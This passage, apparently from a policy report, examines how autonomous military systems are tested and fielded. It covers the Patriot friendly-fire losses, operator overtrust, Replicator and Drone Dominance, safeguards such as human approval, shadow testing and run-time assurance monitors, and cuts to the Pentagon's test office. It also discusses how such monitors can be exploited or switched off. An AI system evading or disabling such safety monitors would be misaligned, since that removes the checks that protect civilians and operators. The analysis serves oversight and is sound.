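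Two of the dead were the crew of a British Tornado. According to Caplin (2004), a British defence minister at the time, the battery was following its self-defence rules and mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Caplin blamed a combination of factors: Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, the rules of engagement gave friendly aircraft too little protection, and the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. This equipment answers a coded radio signal to show that an aircraft is friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that investigators suspected a power failure, but that the equipment had seemed to the crew to be working.

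The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. Here "autonomous" means the battery was working alone, without its full communications equipment, so nobody elsewhere could easily correct its mistake. It doesn't mean that Patriot used machine learning or chose its own missions.

The scale of the air campaign made rare errors likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while about 60 Patriot batteries were deployed. If every battery had detected every sortie, there would have been 2.46 million chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three errors. The batteries did not detect every flight, so this is only an illustration, but the Defense Science Board also put the possible observations in the millions and concluded that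 very unlikely failures could still kill people.

Patriot shows that long service doesn't guarantee safety, but one system isn't enough evidence that level 9 is no safer than level 7. Patriot's record before 2003 also came from different conditions. The board found that its mostly automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Under NASA's rule, a technology loses level 9 when its environment changes, which would have been a reason to reassess Patriot.

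A more recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait is weaker evidence. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly-Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI Systems*, many observers blame a Kuwaiti Patriot, but anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that a crewed Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. If the sources are right, we can learn little about automated weapons from the incident.

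### Operators who trust too much

Patriot's operators could intervene, but the Army had trained them to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of their other skills, including those needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

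Whether an operator should trust the system's alarms depends on how common real threats are, just as the share of wrong attacks did in the example of tanks on a motorway. Suppose Patriot's software recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile. With 41,000 friendly sorties and nine missiles, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so an operator who believed every alarm would be wrong 82% of the time. With 900 missiles and the same number of sorties, the operator would be wrong only about 4% of the time. An operator who learned to trust the alarms in exercises that simulated the larger attack would be badly prepared for a situation with only nine missiles.

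Operators of a system at level 7 may have no experience with it. They may have seen only the successful demonstration, perhaps with the maker's staff quietly correcting small problems. Browne and Bailey note that whether operators trust the system too much or too little depends partly on how it is presented and what feedback it gives.

The Department of Defense says that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from users to designers, developers and testers. An operator can be a useful backup for errors the testers missed only with the time, information and training to notice them, and a level 7 rating doesn't require evidence of any of these. The department also acknowledges that its measures of how well people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature.

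### What more testing would have caught

More testing would probably have caught several of these failures before they did damage. Engineers can cut the link between a boat's onboard systems and its autonomy software hundreds of times on a bench and check what the boat would do. They could also have connected all 30 boats in harbour before sending them out, and tested Ghost X in a cold chamber. Simulated takeoffs with many combinations of weight and balance might have exposed the error in the YFQ-42A's autopilot, but only if the simulator did not use the same faulty calculation.

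Preventing the towing accident required a precaution more than a test. Anyone who had asked what would happen if the engine started under tow could have disconnected the engine.

The military's system for identifying friendly aircraft, one of Patriot's problems, had performed poorly in many training exercises before 2003, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that no one had properly fixed it. More exercises would have produced the same finding, but the military lacked someone with enough authority and money to act on it. This is one reason the proposed cut to the Pentagon's operational test office matters.

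The loss of the Tornado falls somewhere in between. Routine trials would rarely combine a silent identification device, an isolated battery and an aircraft whose flight path resembled a missile's. If each condition occurred independently in one trial in 100, all three would coincide once in a million trials. Running more routine trials would therefore have been close to useless. Testers who suspected the combination could have arranged it in an afternoon by flying an aircraft with its device switched off towards a battery with no radio link and no live missiles, and that trial might have saved two lives.

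Testing can't reveal every way a system might fail. Testers can't reproduce a deception that an enemy has not yet invented, measure an error rate of one in a million with a few hundred trials, or test a system for a job that nobody has thought of. According to Defense News, the GARC was designed for a limited set of tasks, and the Navy now also uses it for escort work. A boat that patrols well alone may be dangerous close to the ship it is escorting, but testers could not start checking for that until somebody proposed the new job.

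## The case for fielding early, its safeguards and its oversight

The people who use a machine often find new uses for it, which is one reason to give it to them before level 8, while engineers can still change it. Supporters of early fielding accept that a prototype will have faults, but they argue that soldiers will find many of them faster than testers on a range would, and that waiting also has drawbacks.

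A unit using a system on real operations finds practical faults, such as connectors that fill with mud and menus that are unreadable at night. It also faces the real enemy, whose methods may change several times during a long test programme.

The argument for fielding early is stronger for software, because engineers can send a correction to a whole fleet in a day, while changing a gearbox takes months. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found that commercial companies develop such systems far faster than the US Navy develops ships and aircraft. It warned that the Navy might fail to meet the fleet's urgent needs, and recommended developing the systems in repeated short cycles. GAO usually argues for more caution in weapons buying, which makes its support for speed here somewhat more persuasive.

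Supporters also point to rivals, above all China. Steckler (2026) argues in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that an army that waits for a major war to adopt autonomous drones may be too late. It would have to find alternatives to Chinese parts, expand its factories, and rewrite its doctrine and training while fighting.

Ukraine provides the best evidence for fielding quickly, but most of it concerns drones flown by pilots. Ukraine has used as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month to offset Russia's larger forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). AI guidance, used only on the final approach, has made some of them several times as likely to hit. Steckler, who interviewed members of the Ukrainian armed forces, found that drone autonomy still needs a lot of help from pilots. Ukraine's experience therefore shows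 that an army can issue cheap drones quickly and improve them from users' reports, but it is much weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. Ukraine also accepted the risks of early fielding while fighting for its survival, and an army at peace has more time.

### Replicator and Drone Dominance

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. A former defence official said the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. Officials told MeriTalk that they had thousands more on contract, and supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that the programme's more important success was changing how the Pentagon buys such equipment.

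That defence has some merit, since a first attempt at faster buying could bring benefits later. But Replicator's setbacks included software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays, according to WJBC, a radio station summarising a Wall Street Journal report. Its purchases included Anduril's Altius and Ghost X, two of the drones with publicly reported failures. The Congressional Research Service also questioned whether the chosen systems had the range and weather resistance to fight in the Pacific, as the plan intended. In late 2025 the Pentagon moved the programme to a new group under Special Operations Command.

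The Drone Dominance programme has gone faster. It buys one-way attack drones after competitions in which military operators fly them, and aims to acquire more than 200,000 by 2027. In the first competition, in early 2026, only 24% of drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, a few months later, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Some of the gain may come from a different set of entrants, but supporters can fairly call it rapid improvement.

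The second competition also weakens the claim that proper testing takes too long. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models, an average of 81 per model. Testing to a 95% reliability standard takes as few as 59 trials, so a programme built for speed can run enough of them within weeks. Harper reports the drones' rankings and distances but not their failure rates.

Testing didn't hold up deliveries either. Companies were supposed to deliver the first order within four and a half months. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that more than five months after the competition they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones. Roblin blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with American restrictions on Chinese components. The Pentagon could have run several more weeks of trials while the factories waited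 for parts. The drones in this order are also piloted by video link, so the programme offers little evidence about fielding autonomy early.

### The case for testing first

People who want operational testing finished before fielding often cite the M16 rifle. The US Army sent it to Vietnam without adequate testing, and it malfunctioned in combat. That scandal and others led Congress to create an independent operational test office in the Pentagon in 1983. Three years later, after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley fighting vehicle, Congress also made the office responsible for live-fire testing, which involves shooting at a vehicle to see whether its crew would survive. In both cases, the people running the programme had reasons to judge it favourably, and soldiers would have borne the consequences.

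Starting early with immature technology can also waste the time it was meant to save. GAO found that, since 2018, nine programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast track with several immature technologies have made limited progress in maturing them. If a fault appears once hundreds of boats exist, each needs the repair, and units may have planned around a feature that engineers now have to remove.

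Steckler adds that failures can turn soldiers against a technology. A platoon whose robot truck drives into a ditch on its first outing may leave the next one in the depot, even if engineers have since corrected the fault. Too little testing could therefore slow adoption more than a longer trial would have.

### What the two sides dispute

Few people on either side want to keep prototypes away from soldiers until level 8. In December 2025 GAO recommended involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' opinions throughout development. It found that the Pentagon's rules for its main and middle-tier programmes largely left these practices out. Supporters of early fielding should like all three. The two sides disagree over how many machines to buy before the evidence is available, who judges that evidence, and who gets hurt if the judgement is wrong.

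Defence secretary Hegseth argued for speed in a November 2025 speech on procurement reform, quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026): "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a reasonable trade if the acquisition risk is financial, such as paying for three competing prototypes and scrapping two. But skipping operational tests reduces the risk of a late programme by increasing the risk to the people who use the system.

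One argument for fielding early is that delay can lead to more deaths. In a hypothetical case, an army sends 500 crewed supply trucks a month through dangerous territory, and ambushes kill one driver for every 250 runs, or two a month. The army has a robot truck at level 7 and is considering a six-month operational test, during which 12 drivers would die. If the robot truck would kill one person in every 1,000 runs, fielding it now would cause three deaths over the same period and save nine lives.

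But nobody knows that the figure is one in 1,000. If the evidence is 59 runs without a death, the true rate could be almost one in 20, which would mean about 150 deaths in six months. The army would stop using the truck long before 150 people had died, but only after the first few deaths.

The test could take about six and a half weeks instead of six months. To show at 95% confidence that the truck kills less often than once in 250 runs, the army needs 748 runs in which the truck kills no one and no driver on board has to stop it from killing someone. At 500 runs a month, ambushes would kill about three drivers before the test ended. Those deaths would still be terrible, but they are a quarter of the number that supporters of immediate fielding would cite, and the army would then know whether the truck was safer than its drivers.

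Who gets hurt also matters. A driver's comrades might accept a faulty robot truck in exchange for fewer ambush deaths, but the villagers along the road have not agreed to that trade. Similarly, Replicator's idea of a drone that commanders can afford to lose covers only the loss of the drone, not the much greater damage that even a cheap drone could do, such as destroying a hospital.

Early fielding is easiest to defend when few machines are involved, failures mostly damage the machines themselves, and someone records what happens. Twenty scout drones in one battalion could meet those conditions, but an order for 60,000 attack drones would not.

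### Limits on area, time and targets

Commanders can make early use safer by restricting it. The simplest restriction is to use the system only where there are few people or objects it could harm by mistake.

A drone whose software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank will make an average of 0.3 wrong attacks per mission if it searches a busy district for three hours and sees 300 civilian vehicles. If its commander limits it to 20 minutes over a stretch of front that civilians have left, it might see three such vehicles, and the average falls to 0.003, a hundred times lower with the same software. Commanders can also match the limits to the tests, for example by allowing flights only in daylight if nobody has tested the drone at night.

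These limits depend on the commander's information, and a road that was empty yesterday may be full of refugees today. They also depend on the accuracy of the drone's navigation. If an enemy jams satellite navigation and the drone's own estimate of its position drifts by 2% of the distance flown, the error could be 400 metres after 20 kilometres, so planners would have to draw the boundary at least that far from the nearest village.

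A limit on target types is weaker, because it depends on the same recognition software. An order to attack only tanks does not protect a bus that the software mislabels as a tank. The limit works better when the target has a physical feature that civilian objects rarely share, such as the signal of a particular military radar.

### Human approval

Requiring an operator to approve each attack adds a second check without any new technology. If the operator catches nine out of ten wrong proposals, the drone's error rate falls from one civilian vehicle in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

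It is hard for an operator to keep catching nine out of ten wrong proposals. If one operator supervises 30 drones and each proposes a target every ten minutes, the operator has 20 seconds to understand each situation and decide, and may start approving everything. If the operator catches only two wrong proposals in ten, the error rate is eight in 10,000, barely better than the software alone. The army can measure how many errors operators catch before deployment by including known wrong targets in exercises and counting how many the operator stops.

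The operator also usually sees only what the drone's camera sees, so a good decoy may fool both the operator and the drone. Approval requires a radio link, and armies want autonomy on attack drones largely because jamming cuts that link. Human approval is therefore often unavailable when autonomy is most useful, and a commander has to choose in advance whether a drone that loses contact will return or continue alone.

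### Advice before action

An army can also put the software through shadow testing, in which it only makes recommendations, before letting it act. Reconnaissance drones could carry the targeting software and mark the vehicles it would have attacked. If 50 drones each fly two missions a day and mark three vehicles per mission, they produce 3,000 recommendations in ten days. If none were wrong, and they were independent and representative, the army could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong.

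No other safeguard produces so much evidence at so little risk. The army should decide beforehand how many errors would stop the software from moving to the next stage, because after months of work people will be strongly tempted to excuse a bad result.

Somebody still has to find out which of the software's recommendations were right. Behind enemy lines, there may be no way to check whether a blurred shape was a missile launcher or a milk tanker. Analysts who have already seen the software's answer may simply agree with it. Ten drones that mark the same lorry provide only one piece of evidence.

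Opponents have no reason to develop decoys against software that has only given advice and never attacked them, so its error rate may rise once it starts to act.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance uses an onboard monitor that overrides the autonomy when it is about to break a safety limit. Several times a second, the monitor calculates where the autonomy's latest command would put the vehicle a moment later. It checks whether a simple backup manoeuvre, such as a full stop, would still keep the vehicle within the limit from there. If so, it lets the command through; otherwise, it carries out the backup manoeuvre.

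A boat that approaches a pier at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second every second needs 50 metres to stop (10² / 2). A half-second delay adds 5 metres and an allowance for sensor error might add 10, so the monitor has to act 65 metres from the pier. At twice the speed, it has to act at 220 metres. Engineers can verify a monitoring program this simple even if nobody can explain the neural network that steers the boat.

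The method has a good record in crewed aircraft. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that takes control and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

A monitor can enforce only limits that it can calculate from reliable sensors. It can enforce a minimum distance to the ground, but not a ban on attacking ambulances, because recognising an ambulance is the hard part of following that rule. The backup manoeuvre also has to be safe. Hovering or stopping usually is, but a boat that stops in a shipping lane may cause the collision that stopping was meant to prevent, as the 30 idle boats of May 2025 might have done. An enemy who learns the rule can also exploit it, for instance by leaving empty dinghies in a channel to halt a whole flotilla, and a commander under fire would then want to switch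 the monitor off.

### Monitoring and retesting

After an update, engineers can repeat a standard set of tests, although these can find only the problems they cover. Engineers can then send the new version to three boats out of 30 before the rest, and return to the old version if something goes wrong. Releasing updates in stages takes little extra work and prevents one bad update from disabling the whole fleet at once.

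Monitoring in service should catch some of the rest, but it is slower than people tend to expect. Suppose a fleet fails on 2% of its missions until an update raises the rate to 6%. If its managers investigate whenever they see three or more failures in 50 missions, they would have a false alarm about 8% of the time before the update and miss the problem 42% of the time after it. Monitoring would detect an error that happens once in 10,000 missions only when it caused an accident.

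Monitoring also requires records. An army can recover the logs from a boat that returns, but a one-way attack drone destroys its logs unless it has already transmitted them. If the drone hits the wrong house, the only witnesses may be people the army cannot or does not question. During early use of level 7 systems, someone outside the unit would need to collect reports of failures, including those that embarrass the unit.

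### The Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the outside reviewer would normally be the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. It approves test plans for the programmes it oversees, checks the results and reports to the defence secretary and Congress, but it doesn't run most tests itself.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. He wrote in a memo that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). That is about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget the Pentagon later proposed for 2027. The office has since recovered some posts. The figures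 below come from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, except for the May total, which Defense News took from the same audit.

| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

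The whole-office totals include posts outside these five areas. The reorganisation also abolished two directorates, one of which handled emerging technologies. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to assess, some in fields they didn't know. Defense News reports that electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which matters for autonomous systems because jamming is one of the conditions they are most likely to face. When the office's outside support contract stopped, staff lost access to test data for about two months.

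The number of programmes on the office's list fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so the cuts don't explain the whole fall.

The largest oversight gap is in the fast-track "middle tier". In February 2026 the office's oversight list included about 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier programmes. Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. Staff worried that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires of major programmes. The office's legal mandate doesn't explicitly cover the fast track, and GAO suggested that Congress consider whether it should.

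The other 95 or so programmes may still test their systems, but without this office checking the work. Many of them have nothing to do with autonomy. GAO found no confirmed case in which the cuts had let a faulty weapon reach troops, but that is weak reassurance when fewer people are looking.

### Withdrawn test reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. A Pentagon official said it did so because foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

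The concern has some merit. A program that reads 25 volumes in a minute could find patterns that no single report reveals, such as a type of sensor that keeps failing in several different weapons. But any serious adversary will have downloaded the old reports years ago. The watchdog group POGO found that on 17 August anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the same website, and it has published its own copies. Secrecy might protect findings in future reports but can do very little to protect those in the old ones.

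In a letter of 12 August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that every one of the reports was unclassified (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They added that the law already lets the Pentagon's testing office put sensitive findings in a classified report as long as it also gives Congress an unclassified one. POGO adds that another law requires the Pentagon to post such reports online. Keeping this arrangement seems a better way to protect sensitive information than removing all the reports. The annual reports are also one of the few places where an outsider could learn how an autonomous weapon at level 8 or 9 performed in its tests.

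### Autonomous Warfare Command

While the test office has shrunk, the Pentagon has been building an organisation to field autonomous systems faster. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It is to bring the services' separate drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with some of a service's buying and training powers. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating such a command requires a law, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

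A single command could make several of the safeguards easier. It could set common rules for updates and keep one log of failures for all the services, so that if the Navy found a fault in shared software, the Army would know the same week. But its mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, is about quickly building and sustaining large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems, and does not mention testing. A commander whose success depends on the number of systems delivered would be a poor judge of whether to stop deliveries, so the command would increase the need for an independent office.

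### How Ukraine does it

Ukraine relies much more on its users. The defence ministry approves new drones through a shortened procedure, and since 2024 the government has awarded units points for strikes they document on video. Units can spend the points on drones and other equipment in an online market run by Brave1, a government body that supports defence technology. A model that works gets more orders within weeks, while units stop buying one that doesn't, so no official has to cancel it.

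Ukraine's system of rewarding units for videos of drone hits is faster than anything in the American system and harder for a manufacturer to influence, but it records mainly successes. A unit earns nothing for a video of a drone that turned back, and has good reason not to upload one of a drone that hit a farmer's tractor. If one model hits with 40 of 100 drones and another with 40 of 60, both produce 40 videos, although the units that fly them will know the difference. Ukraine would need to log every launch to calculate a failure rate from its extensive experience, and the United States could require the same of any unit that receives a system at level 7.
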